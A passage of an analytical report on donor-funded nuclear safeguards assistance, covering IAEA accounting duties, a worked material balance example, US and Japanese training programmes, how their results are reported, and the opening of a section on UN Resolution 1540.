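# Donor-funded nuclear safeguards assistance: what lasted, and what compute accounting could take from it

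## How states account for nuclear material, and who helps those that cannot

Nuclear safeguards assistance is help from governments and international bodies for states that must account for their nuclear material but lack the laws, staff or instruments to do it well. The material is uranium, plutonium and thorium in civil use, including reactor fuel, laboratory samples and the depleted uranium that shields some radiation sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, checks the accounts for signs that a state has diverted material to weapons. Donors were already paying for training in 1980, when the US Department of Energy and the IAEA ran a two-week course near Santa Fe, New Mexico, on how to design and operate a national accounting system (its proceedings are the *International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards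 purposes*). Larger programmes followed in the 1990s, with equipment, databases and long-term advice. Some have since ended or shrunk, so their results can show what lasted after funding ended or fell, which also bears on proposals for national accounts of the AI chips in data centres.

### The duty to keep accounts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which places all the state's nuclear material under verification. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that deals with non-proliferation, says in a booklet that the state must report all imports, exports, stocks and flows of the material, as well as the design of its nuclear facilities. The IAEA must then establish that these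 declarations are correct and complete.

All these agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Its paragraph 7 obliges the state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" all its safeguarded material. This state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC) comprises the laws, records, measurements and inspections by which a state knows what it holds and where. According to an early IAEA article on these systems, the committee that negotiated the template in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

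Paragraph 32 sets out what the system should contain. The details for each state go into a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, but the general list is this:

- measurements of what a site receives, produces, ships, loses and still holds;
- estimates of how precise and accurate those measurements are;
- a procedure for reviewing differences between a sender's figure and a receiver's;
- physical inventories, in which staff count and measure what is actually there;
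- a way to evaluate stocks and losses that nobody has measured;
- records and reports for each material balance area, a bounded part of a site for which staff can draw up a separate account;
- checks that people are following the accounting procedures;
- reports to the IAEA.

Nearly everything on paragraph 32's list depends on a law and an office to administer it, though the paragraph mentions neither. The agreement binds the state, but a fuel plant or a university laboratory answers to domestic law and can refuse to measure, keep records or admit inspectors unless that law requires it to. A safeguards authority must hold the powers that the law creates. The IAEA calls this body an SRA, for "state or regional authority", because the European Commission and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency do part of the work for their members. The authority runs the SSAC and reports to the IAEA.

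A state with a new safeguards agreement must send the IAEA an initial report on all its safeguarded material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. Reports of changes in stock must reach the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, and the result of a physical inventory within 30 days of the count. Operators must keep the underlying records for at least five years.

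Paragraph 7 also provides for the IAEA to check the national figures with its own measurements and observations. But paragraph 31 requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, so inspectors start from the state's records. Poor records therefore make more work for the IAEA, and they can have more serious consequences for the state. NNSA's list of acts that could amount to noncompliance includes failing to declare material and altering a facility's design without telling the IAEA. A state can do either by accident if its national authority does not know what operators are doing.

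Under paragraph 15, the state and the IAEA each pay for their own responsibilities, and the IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. The state is therefore responsible for the cost of its national system, and donors who cover part of it do so by choice.

### One balance, worked through

The central tool is the material balance. Take a plant that begins the period with 100.0 kg of nuclear material by its last physical count. It receives 20.0 kg and ships 15.0 kg. The books should now show

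100.0 + 20.0 − 15.0 = 105.0 kg.

Staff stop the process, count and measure everything, and find 104.6 kg, which is 0.4 kg less than the records show. This difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF). Under INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification is a statement of the MUF for each material balance area, with its limits of accuracy.

The limits of accuracy decide what the 0.4 kg means. Suppose (these figures are only for illustration) that the opening and closing counts each carry a standard uncertainty of 0.2 kg, and the receipts and shipments 0.1 kg each. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

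√(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.32 kg.

A gap of 0.4 kg is then only a little larger than ordinary measurement error, and nobody would conclude much from it. If the same plant had better instruments, with an uncertainty of 0.05 kg on each count and 0.03 kg on each transfer, the combined uncertainty would drop to about 0.08 kg. The 0.4 kg gap would be nearly five times the expected error, and someone would have to explain it.

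Small shortfalls can also add up over time. Suppose that the material is plutonium and that the plant with the poorer instruments comes up 0.4 kg short in each of twenty successive periods. The total is 8 kg, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The uncertainty grows much more slowly than the total. Each closing count is also the next period's opening count, so the intermediate counts cancel out, leaving the first count, the last count and forty transfers, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.7 kg. The total shortfall is far larger than that, even though no single balance would have looked alarming. A scale that always reads slightly wrong could produce the same figures as repeated small thefts, so the template calls for calibration data in the operating records.

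An authority that receives this balance needs to know whether the plant's stated uncertainties are believable. It should also compare the receipts with the sender's papers. If the sending plant had recorded the delivery as 20.2 kg, the books would first have shown 105.2 kg, and the report would need a separate line for the 0.2 kg difference before arriving at 105.0 kg. The authority may ask for a recount, or for an estimate of how much material has stuck in pipes and filters. It must correct the records if it finds a mistake, send the balance to the IAEA within the 30 days, and answer the agency's questions afterwards. If the facts suggest a loss above the limit agreed in the Subsidiary Arrangements, it must send the IAEA a special report without delay.

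This accounting requires a person who understands the calculation, an instrument whose readings that person trusts, and the legal power to send an inspector to the plant, but it doesn't require advanced mathematics.

### Where national systems fall short

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) has a section on national systems under "areas of difficulty". It covers the information that states provide, the access they allow, the technical effectiveness of their systems, and their cooperation and logistical support. Such difficulties usually result from four weaknesses.

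The most basic problem is the lack of a law in force. A government can sign a safeguards agreement years before its parliament passes the legislation that would bind operators, and until then the national authority depends on operators cooperating voluntarily.

Staffing is another problem. In a state with one research reactor or none, safeguards may be the part-time job of one or two people in a radiation protection office who also license hospital X-ray machines. When one of them leaves, the state can lose much of its ability to account for nuclear material. A training course helps only if the person who took it stays or teaches a successor.

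Many authorities also have no instruments of their own, so they cannot check an operator's figures and can only compare one document with another. Some reports arrive late or contain errors, such as a wrong batch number or a receipt that matches no shipment, which the IAEA must query one by one. These reporting problems often result from the other weaknesses. The IAEA has tried to make reporting easier with a secure web portal for declarations, which 127 states had joined by the end of June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the director general's yearly report to member states.

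Outsiders cannot easily tell how many states have each of these gaps. INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from publishing most of what it learns in applying a safeguards agreement, and the agency keeps its advice to individual states confidential.

### Small quantities, and what happens when a state outgrows them

The full set of procedures would make little sense for many states. Since 1974, a state with minimal or no nuclear activity has been able to add a small quantities protocol to its agreement, which suspends most of the procedures in the agreement's second part. Under the original criteria, the state could have no nuclear material in a facility, and its total holdings could not exceed the exemption limits in INFCIRC/153. These are broadly one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (with the uranium weighted by its enrichment), ten tonnes of natural uranium, and twenty tonnes of thorium.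 The protocol does not suspend the duty to maintain an SSAC, which is in paragraph 7, in the first part of the agreement.

The original protocol suspended both the initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out ordinary verification, so the agency had to trust that the state's holdings were small. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a revised text that restores the initial report and the right to make ad hoc and special inspections. The revised protocol is also unavailable to any state with an existing or planned facility.

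By the IAEA's count, 86 states had a protocol on the revised text at the end of June 2025, and 13 still had the original one. Together they make up about half of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement. In its statement for 2019, the IAEA still drew a conclusion for every state with a comprehensive agreement in force where it applied safeguards. It has since decided that it can no longer do so for states with the original protocol. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board that June, urges those states to update the protocol or give it up. So even states with almost no nuclear material now face some pressure to have an office that can compile an initial report and receive an inspector.

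A state faces a harder task when it decides to build a reactor. Under the revised criteria, it loses the protocol at the planning stage, before any fuel arrives. It must then supply design information early, agree the Subsidiary Arrangements, set up material balance areas and meet monthly reporting deadlines, often with the same one or two officials who previously monitored a few drums of uranium compounds. Training people takes longer than the deadlines allow. The IAEA's traineeship for young professionals alone lasts nine months.

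Saudi Arabia, for example, rescinded its protocol in the year to June 2025. Its energy minister had announced the decision in September 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The kingdom had money and some time to prepare, and had already taken part in an IAEA assistance programme. A poorer state on the same path would need outside help before signing a reactor contract.

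Many states have also taken on an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. In the early 1990s, inspectors found an undeclared weapons programme in Iraq and signs that North Korea was hiding plutonium. Accounts of declared material could not show whether states had anything they had not declared, so in 1997 the Board approved a model protocol to address this gap. By mid-2025, additional protocols were in force for 144 states. Under a protocol, the state's authority must collect more information, some of it from firms and research institutes that hold no nuclear material and have never dealt with a safeguards inspector.

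### Who helps, and with what

The IAEA itself provides some assistance. On request, it sends an advisory mission of its own staff and outside experts, known as ISSAS, to review a national system and agree a plan of action. Since September 2020 it has also run COMPASS, which puts together a package of assistance for each state. The package includes help with legislation and equipment procurement, computing support, fellowships and coaching, according to Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*. The pilot covered seven states, including Saudi Arabia. The first regular cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. The IAEA announced at a symposium in November 2026 that this cycle was complete, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

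COMPASS depends on financial and in-kind contributions from IAEA members and other partners, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS* page. Voluntary money outside the agency's regular budget is called extrabudgetary funding, and a donor can withdraw it. The donors include the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Commission. Saudi Arabia is both a recipient and a donor.

Other help goes directly from one country to another. The largest American effort for national safeguards systems is the International Nuclear Safeguards and Engagement Program (INSEP). *NNSA's next generation safeguards initiative to define an effective state system*, a 2010 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes work ranging from drafting national legislation to advising facility operators on waste management. According to the paper, INSEP had cooperated with foreign partners for over two decades,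 but had begun to emphasize SSACs only recently, as nuclear power spread to countries with little nuclear infrastructure. Smaller schemes include one that Finland's nuclear regulator runs with the African Commission on Nuclear Energy.

| Programme | Funder | Start | Purpose | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly for IAEA safeguards** | | | | |
| IAEA safeguards traineeship | IAEA, with support from member states | 1983 | Young professionals for national authorities | Nine months of teaching and practice |
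| INSEP | United States | Before 1990; focus on SSACs by 2010 | Stronger national safeguards systems | Legal drafting, training, advice to authorities and operators |
| COMPASS | Voluntary contributions to the IAEA | 2020 | Stronger SSACs and safeguards authorities | Tailored packages: law, training, equipment, software, staff |
| **For safeguards and for security against theft** | | | | |
| Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security (ISCN) | Japan | 2010 | Skills in both fields, chiefly in Asia | Courses and practical exercises |
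| **Mainly against theft** | | | | |
| Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) | United States | 1995 | Protection of material at sites in Russia and other countries | Physical barriers, sensors, measuring instruments, accounting software, training |
| **For wider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** | | | | |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | States and organisations that answer requests | 2004 | Keeping such weapons and materials from non-state actors | A committee that matches requests with offers |
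| Centres of Excellence | European Union | 2010 | National and regional capacity against all such risks | Needs assessments, action plans, regional projects |

The groups can use the same tools, such as scales and databases, but they guard against different people. IAEA safeguards exist because a government might divert its own material, so the accounts must satisfy an outside inspector. In a programme against theft, the government is assumed to be trustworthy and the threat is someone like an employee with a key. The accounts must quickly show, at the site, that a particular container is missing, and no international body needs to see them. Russia is a nuclear-weapon state where the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under a voluntary agreement. American money there paid for protection against theft rather than compliance with a comprehensive agreement.

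The records of the broader programmes need the most careful interpretation because they cover more than nuclear material. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to account for and secure sensitive materials, but a request for assistance under it may concern border controls or a pathogen laboratory, as may a Centres of Excellence project. A long list of completed projects under either is therefore weak evidence that anyone can close a material balance.

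### What would count as lasting

Suppose a donor gives an authority a gamma spectrometer, an instrument that can estimate uranium's enrichment from its radiation, and trains four people to use it. The instrument and the training are outputs, meaning what the programme delivered. If the authority can then check an operator's figures for itself and send correct reports on time, that is an outcome, meaning what the recipient can now do. A lasting outcome is what the recipient still does after support has ended. By then the spectrometer may have broken and two of the four people may have left, so a lasting outcome depends on the authority repairing or replacing the instrument from its own budget and training somebody new.

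The form of help may affect whether it lasts. A course runs for a week or two, and then the teacher leaves. In mentoring, an experienced practitioner works repeatedly with the same authority or site, which gives both sides a chance to notice problems such as an instrument that hasn't been used since the last visit. But mentoring costs more per person, and the recipient can come to depend on the mentor.

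The test is whether the function continued after the donor stopped paying. An authority that replaces a donated database with a better one of its own passes, because the test concerns the function rather than the equipment. Applying the test requires the date support ended and at least one observation from after it. If the donor has never stopped paying, the programme has not yet been tested, however good its results look.

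Judging assistance by whether it lasted seems too strict for emergency work against theft. A fence that kept thieves away from plutonium through ten chaotic years was probably worth the money, even if it then fell down. This defence is weaker for help with safeguards accounting, because nearly any grant will end before the state's duty does. INFCIRC/153 provides for an agreement to stay in force for as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for the state to bear its own costs throughout.

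It is harder to tell how much the assistance affected whether a state's accounts lasted. A government that keeps its accounts going after a donor leaves might have built the system later without help, and one that lets them lapse may have had a budget crisis that training could not have prevented. Ideally, one would compare similar states with and without help, using measurements from before and after the assistance.

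The measurements that would make this possible are mostly kept private. The 2010 *NNSA's next generation safeguards initiative to define an effective state system* sets out a model of the competencies a national system needs, and INSEP hoped to use it to judge whether its training met its objectives. But the model was for a state's internal use, "not intended for comparison or outside evaluation". ISSAS missions also end in a confidential report to the state, as Yamada notes. This confidentiality is reasonable, since few governments would invite an honest review if their neighbours could read it. Public reports tend to cover outputs instead. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reported over 20 training events and more than 358 experts trained, from 147 states.

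## What the US and Japanese programmes report about their own work

Like the IAEA, the governments that pay for safeguards assistance mostly publish figures on what they have delivered. The United States and Japan have done so for over a decade, in enough detail to show how much they taught and, in some years, on which subjects. Their reports contain far less about what the trainees did after they returned to work.

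### The American programme and its aims

NNSA gives no clear starting date for INSEP. The 2010 Los Alamos paper described its foreign partnerships as over two decades old, and Durbin, an NNSA official, used the same phrase in *Innovations in DOE/NNSA's International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*, an abstract for an IAEA symposium. In a brochure, however, NNSA (2014) presented INSEP as the international arm of its Next Generation Safeguards Initiative, which began in 2008. NNSA most likely moved existing partnerships into the new initiative and widened their purpose. At the time, the IAEA expected about 30 countries to start nuclear power programmes in the coming years, and all of them would need people who could run a national accounting system.

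NNSA's undated booklet *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program* lists three objectives: to promote adherence to IAEA safeguards agreements, to build "sustainable capacity" in national systems, and to test and deploy new safeguards technology. Anyone can look up whether an agreement has entered into force. Using a new instrument in a plant shows whether it works, although the IAEA may end up using it more than the partner state does. Sustainable capacity is much harder to demonstrate because it has to last.

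### An engagement, step by step

An engagement can begin with a request from a state or from the IAEA. Durbin describes partners ranging from countries with small quantities of nuclear material to those with advanced fuel cycles. According to the NNSA booklet, how much INSEP does in each country depends on the country's fuel cycle, its plans for nuclear power, the state of its accounting system and its history of cooperation. NNSA does not explain there how it ranks candidates, so an outsider cannot tell how often it picks countries with the weakest accounting systems and how often it picks keen governments that might have improved anyway.

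American specialists then consult the staff of the national system, other officials and the IAEA about what is missing. One state may have no reliable way to send the IAEA complete information on time. Another may need to persuade its own ministries and universities that safeguards apply to them. A state with an established industry may have a measurement problem that its staff cannot solve.

The courses that follow cover most of the work of a safeguards authority and of the plants it oversees. The 2014 NNSA brochure lists physical inventories, inspections, additional protocol declarations, information management and non-destructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without altering or consuming it. INSEP teaches regulators, inspectors and plant operators, and gives shorter seminars to policymakers. It also runs workshops for future trainers, including one in South Korea where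 participants practised identifying nuclear material with a hand-held gamma-ray detector.

Specialists also review a partner's laws, regulations and procedures. By 2014 NNSA had given sustained help with additional protocols to twelve countries, including Morocco, Vietnam and Iraq. Foreign reviewers can improve a draft law, but the country's own parliament has to pass it.

Help with equipment is more specific to each site. INSEP worked with Brazil's nuclear energy commission to upgrade an instrument that measures the uranium in fresh fuel bundles. At the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan, INSEP staff worked with the operators, the IAEA and Kazakh officials to measure holdup, the material stuck in pipes and equipment. Some projects test new technology. INSEP and European partners tested a prototype that measures the contents of uranium hexafluoride cylinders from outside. Such trials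 may help the IAEA's future inspections more than the host country's current accounts.

Neither brochure describes a follow-up visit after the help has ended to check whether the authority still uses the instrument or follows the new procedure. A separate visit may seem unnecessary in NNSA's long partnerships, since the same specialists often come back for the next project, but these partnerships also don't test whether the partner can manage alone.

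### What NNSA counts

In 2014 INSEP had more than 25 partners and more than 100 technical projects under way, and it trained over 500 foreign practitioners a year. It had completed more than 240 projects and deployed over 30 new or customised technologies. The undated booklet reports over 40 partner countries and organisations.

In its *FY 2019 Impact Report*, NNSA gives a much larger number, with 85 countries and five regional and international organisations "engaged" in fiscal 2019. This figure is for the Office of International Nuclear Safeguards, INSEP's parent office, so it does not show growth from 25 partners to 85. The office also reported 62 bilateral and multilateral events that year, fewer than the number of countries, so many of the 85 must have shared an event with others. NNSA does not define "engaged" in the report, and for some countries it may have meant sending one official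 to a regional workshop.

Its count of technologies uses a stricter definition. NNSA's *FY 2020 Impact Report* defines a transferred tool as a technology, standard, method or piece of software that a country or international body has "deployed and used" to fix a known deficiency in safeguards. As written, that definition comes close to counting an outcome, but six of the seven transfers in the report went to the IAEA or its laboratories, and the agency was still evaluating at least two of them. The seventh was a hand-held gamma spectrometer for Mongolia's inspectors, and the report came out too early to show whether they kept using it.

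These numbers may also understate some of INSEP's more useful work. Durbin calls INSEP "much more than a training program". A good regulation or a solved measurement problem could outlast the effects of dozens of courses, but each would add only one to a count of projects.

### Liberia and Benin

The clearest result NNSA claims is in two West African states, Liberia and Benin. Liberia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and Benin in 1972, but neither had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force when NNSA's safeguards office held workshops in both countries in fiscal 2019. NNSA reports that both countries afterwards brought all their safeguards agreements into force, including additional protocols.

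Two governments that had gone more than 45 years without an agreement completed the process at about the time American specialists came to explain it, which suggests that the explanations may have helped. Officials in a small ministry may well have needed someone to tell them what the agreement would require and how little it would cost a country with almost no nuclear material.

However, a safeguards agreement takes much longer than a workshop of a few days. A government has to negotiate the text, the IAEA's Board of Governors must approve it, and both sides must sign it before it can enter into force. Many countries also need a vote in parliament. NNSA gives no dates for these steps. If a government had already signed its agreement before the workshop, the workshop can only have helped with the last stage, bringing the agreement into force.

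The decision to bring an agreement into force could also have led to the workshop, since a government that has made that decision has good reason to host one. NNSA names two successes, Liberia and Benin, but doesn't say how many other states without an agreement it approached in those years. If it held ten such workshops and eight were not followed by an agreement entering into force, it would seem more likely that Liberia and Benin were about to act anyway.

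It seems plausible that the workshops contributed. Crediting them with more would require the dates of signature and ratification, and preferably an account from officials in Liberia and Benin of what had delayed the agreements. Even then, the result would be a legal duty for both states to account for nuclear material, which does not show whether they had anyone able to do so.

### The budget from fiscal 2024 to 2027

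The published budget does not list INSEP separately. The closest line is International Nuclear Safeguards, which also pays for technology, support for the IAEA's work in Iran, and a uranium enrichment platform for testing safeguards methods. The table uses figures from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) and *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

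| US$ million | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear Safeguards | 76.2 | 94.2 | 83.6 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control (whole programme) | 212.4 | 227.0 | 221.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 |

The safeguards budget line grew by almost a quarter in 2025, and the Department of Energy then asked to cut it by 11%. It explained the changes only for the programme as a whole. It wanted to spend less on the enrichment platform, which was nearly complete, and less on international engagements, training and verification exercises. Part of the money would go to export controls on semiconductors and to new safeguards technology. It also wanted partner countries to pay more of the cost of their own safeguards. If they do, that will test how much capacity INSEP has built.

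Congress gave the whole programme $9 million less than the department had requested for 2026. It is unclear how much of that came out of safeguards, because the Department of Energy has since regrouped its figures under three new headings. One of these, for industrial supply chains, has the same 2025 total as the old export control line, so the safeguards money must be under the other two, on civil nuclear cooperation and on monitoring and verification. Together those fell about 12%, from $185.3 million in 2025 to $163.4 million in 2026. If safeguards took a proportional share of the cut, it received roughly $83 million, close to the original request. This is only an estimate, and it does not show INSEP's share.

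The department has requested 1% more for the whole programme in 2027 and expects no significant changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, some members of Congress have brought up proposed cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff. Most of the proposed budget cuts fall on other programmes, chiefly those against theft and smuggling, where the request is 26% lower.

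The priorities have changed more visibly than the totals. In 2019 NNSA counted the countries it had engaged. The 2027 request still includes plans to help partner countries build their own controls over nuclear material, but its training figure is for 27 American reactor designers, who learned how to make new reactors easier to safeguard. That training may well help future inspections, but it does little for an authority with two staff and no spectrometer.

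### Japan's centre and its accounting courses

Japan promised a training centre at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit in Washington and opened ISCN that December. The centre belongs to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a research body that runs nuclear facilities, so its instructors can draw on experience of keeping accounts as well as inspecting them. Naoi, Robertson and Noro (2016), in *The Capacity-Building Support Activities of the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation*, describe visits, begun before the centre opened, to ask South-East Asian countries what training they needed. ISCN later extended these surveys to countries such as Bangladesh, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

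ISCN teaches nuclear security, safeguards with national accounting systems, and the international framework of treaties and rules. The main safeguards course is a two-week regional course on the SSAC, and ISCN built a team of instructors for it with help from NNSA and Sandia National Laboratories, according to *Good practices in provision of nuclear safeguards and security training courses* (2017). Shorter courses cover non-destructive assay and additional protocols, including the visits that IAEA inspectors can make under them. ISCN also works with the IAEA to help run training for states with small quantities protocols.

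The regional and international courses take place at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, and the bilateral ones either there or in the partner country. JAEA's *Instructor Training Program* page lists national safeguards training in Iran among the bilateral courses. Other courses are for Japanese staff only. *ISCN/JAEA Safeguards Training Activity*, an outline on the website of the regional safeguards network APSN, includes a schedule of regional and international safeguards courses for 2025 and 2026 and a list of national ones since 2024.

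Participants practise with radiation measurement equipment and move through facilities in virtual reality. For training on the additional protocol, ISCN has made videos of an inspector's visit, and the IAEA shares them with its member states. The most elaborate training site is for physical protection against intruders and consists of a field with fences, sensors, cameras and a mock alarm station.

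ISCN's partners supply some of the teaching. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre sends lecturers for the SSAC course and helps with non-destructive assay. NNSA exchanges materials and participants with ISCN.

In April 2025 JAEA merged ISCN with its centre for training nuclear engineers and researchers. The new body kept the initials, but its remit now includes reactor engineering, emergency response and environmental monitoring. Anyone comparing future totals with past ones will have to check which of these subjects each total includes.

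### Reading the Japanese totals

ISCN's running totals for 2021 and 2022 come from two research reviews by its parent agency, JAEA: *Development of Technology and Human Capacity Building in the Nuclear Nonproliferation* and *Development of Technology and Human Capacity Building*. The latest total comes from a talk by the centre's Inoue (2025), in *JAEA/ISCN Activity Report*.

| Up to | Courses | Participants | Source |
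|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 100 | 2,748 | Naoi and colleagues |
| August 2016 | 105 | 2,901 | *Good practices in provision of nuclear safeguards and security training courses* |
| March 2021 | Not given | About 4,900 | JAEA |
| March 2022 | Not given | Over 5,800 | JAEA |
| November 2025 | 264 | 6,940 | Inoue |

The total rose by roughly 440 a year between August 2016 and March 2021, and then by about 900 in the year to March 2022. Since then it has grown by a little over 300 a year, which fits the 315 participants Inoue gives for fiscal 2024. The peak is probably due more to online courses than to a surge in demand. ISCN held its first four online courses for overseas trainees in fiscal 2020 and resumed regional courses in person in fiscal 2022, so the record year fell in between. An online course can take far more people, but they get less practice with instruments.

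JAEA's *Capacity Building Support* page lists attendance at seven events between May 2022 and March 2023, with 224 participants in all. A virtual course on nuclear emergencies had 97 of them. The only two safeguards courses on the list were the international SSAC course, with 22 participants, and the regional course on non-destructive assay, with four. Together they had about 12% of the participants. The total counts all participants equally, though the four in the assay course may have learned more that is relevant to a material balance than the 97 in the virtual one.

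The best breakdown by subject is from March 2016. By then, 1,676 of the 2,748 participants had attended the 65 security courses. The other 1,072 had attended 35 courses that included seminars on the international framework as well as safeguards courses, so fewer than 39% of participants had come for safeguards.

Over 60% of the participants came from outside Japan. Naoi and colleagues do not give nationality by course subject, so the number of foreign participants who took a safeguards course is unknown, but it is at most 1,072. Inoue does not break down the 6,940 by subject or nationality, though she reports that they came from 117 countries and six international organisations.

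The total leaves out some of ISCN's teaching. In 2015 ISCN lectured on security culture to 2,300 workers at thirteen Japanese nuclear power plants. The March 2016 count includes fewer than 1,100 Japanese participants over five years, so it must leave out most of these workers. ISCN was probably right not to count a lecture together with a two-week course. But another programme could have included the lectures to raise its total, and few readers would have noticed.

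### When trainees become teachers

Naoi and colleagues report that "many" of the people ISCN trained have since taught others, at the centre or elsewhere, which a count of trainees would not show. They give no number and do not separate Japanese instructors from foreign ones.

The best-documented handover is the one from Sandia to ISCN. In August 2011 Sandia's specialists taught a pilot course on physical protection to JAEA engineers and managers. Two months later those staff gave lectures in the first regional course, with the Americans there to help. By 2016 ISCN supplied most of the instructors and developed most of the material, and only a couple of teachers still came from Sandia each year. ISCN had nearly taken over the courses, although Sandia was still training new instructors. But Japan is rich and has a large nuclear industry, and its agency had engineers to spare, so the arrangement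 may not transfer easily to an authority with two employees.

Indonesia is a somewhat closer comparison. Its nuclear regulator and its nuclear energy agency, which were each setting up a security centre, sent visiting researchers to ISCN to learn how to develop and teach courses. The three bodies then arranged a five-day course in Indonesia for September 2016, again on physical protection, with former visiting researchers as lecturers. Naoi and colleagues do not cover what the Indonesian centres taught later.

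JAEA's Instructor Training Program, which dates from 1996, is a more systematic version of this model. Participants spend three to five weeks in Japan, then teach a follow-up course at home with help from a few Japanese experts. They are supposed to need less help each year. Kazakhstan seems to have taken part on a fair scale. The National Nuclear Center of RK's *Enhancing Human Resources Development with Support of JAEA* (2025) reports that dozens of its specialists have trained in Japan since 2010, and that more than 370 people have attended courses in Kazakhstan with Japanese support.

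However, the programme's instructor courses cover reactor engineering, emergency preparedness and environmental monitoring, but not safeguards. JAEA now runs both kinds of training in one centre, so it could try the same two stages with the SSAC course. For example, a former trainee might teach colleagues to close a material balance using records from their own country's facilities, while a Japanese instructor watches and corrects mistakes. This would test whether the trainee had understood the method, which attending the course at Tokai does not.

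### How many are still in post

Suppose that a programme trains 100 officials, that 20% of those remaining leave safeguards work each year, and that nobody trains their successors. After one year 80 remain, then 64, 51 and 41. After five years there are about 33:

100 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 33.

The programme will still report 100 people trained, because a cumulative total cannot fall. If it trains another 100 newcomers every year, the gap between that total and the number still in post keeps widening. Just after the tenth course, it can report 1,000 trainees, but only about 446 are still in post. The number in post can never exceed 500, because at that level 100 people leave each year, as many as arrive.

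Staff turnover affects small offices more. If an office has two trained officials, each with an independent 20% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 45% chance that both will have left after five years. The state then has nobody who took the course, although it still appears on the donor's list of countries.

The 20% is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies between countries. A regulator who moves to a power plant may still use what she learned, so not every departure is a loss. But the calculation shows that a donor could gain most by having people train their replacements before they leave. If half of those who leave train a capable replacement first, the net loss drops to 10% a year, and 59 of the original 100 posts still have a competent person in them after five years. To get the same result by running more courses, the donor would have to train about 180 people at the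 start.

Neither programme's reports contain the figures needed to check these assumptions. NNSA's two INSEP brochures and its 2019 report include no survey of former trainees, no retention rate and no count of courses that recipients have taken over. The same is true of the ISCN article by Naoi and colleagues, Inoue's 2025 talk and JAEA's training pages. JAEA uses feedback from participants to improve its courses, but the pages do not include the results. At the end of a course, participants can say whether they found it useful, but they cannot yet know whether their employer will let them apply it.

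Online teaching could make some of this easier to track. INSEP considered it in *Learning Management System User Requirements*, a 2021 study from Brookhaven National Laboratory and other organisations, which concluded that existing software could meet most of the programme's needs. INSEP still had to decide which data to collect. It may have done so since, because an undated outline, APSN's *U.S. Efforts to Build Capacity to Implement IAEA Safeguards in Partner* countries, includes an online learning system. Logins and test scores would still not show what trainees did outside the course.

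The Department of Energy already goes further in related fields. Its programme against nuclear smuggling evaluates whether partner countries can operate their detection systems and share what they find. The parent programme also plans exercises to verify that foreign partners are maintaining earlier American security upgrades. In its 2027 request, the department describes these checks as a way to confirm that past assistance was worth the money. It makes no similar commitment for help with national accounting systems.

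A follow-up survey would be cheap by comparison. ISCN had 315 participants in fiscal 2024, few enough for a small team to contact them all after two years and again after five. The team could ask whether they still work on safeguards, when they last checked a physical inventory, and whom they have taught. Governments might object to answers that expose a weak office, but ISCN could address most of that concern by publishing results by course without naming countries.

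## Requests for help under UN Security Council Resolution 1540

The public record of assistance under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 begins with states' requests, whereas the American and Japanese figures count what donors delivered. Requests could be better evidence of need, since a government that submits one has at least identified something it cannot do alone, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anybody helped.

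### What the resolution requires

The Security Council adopted the resolution in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every member state, whatever treaties that state has joined. It aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority. Paragraph 3(a), which the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* reproduces, requires "appropriate effective measures to account for and secure such items" in production, use, storage and transport. The items include materials related to all three kinds of weapon. Other parts of paragraph 3 cover physical protection, borders and exports.

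Paragraph 3(a) of the resolution imposes a much looser duty than INFCIRC/153. The resolution sets no deadlines for reporting a physical inventory and requires no estimate of measurement error, and the 1540 Committee sends no inspectors to compare a state's records with its actual stock. A state with a working system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC) has probably already done most of what paragraph 3(a) requires for that material.

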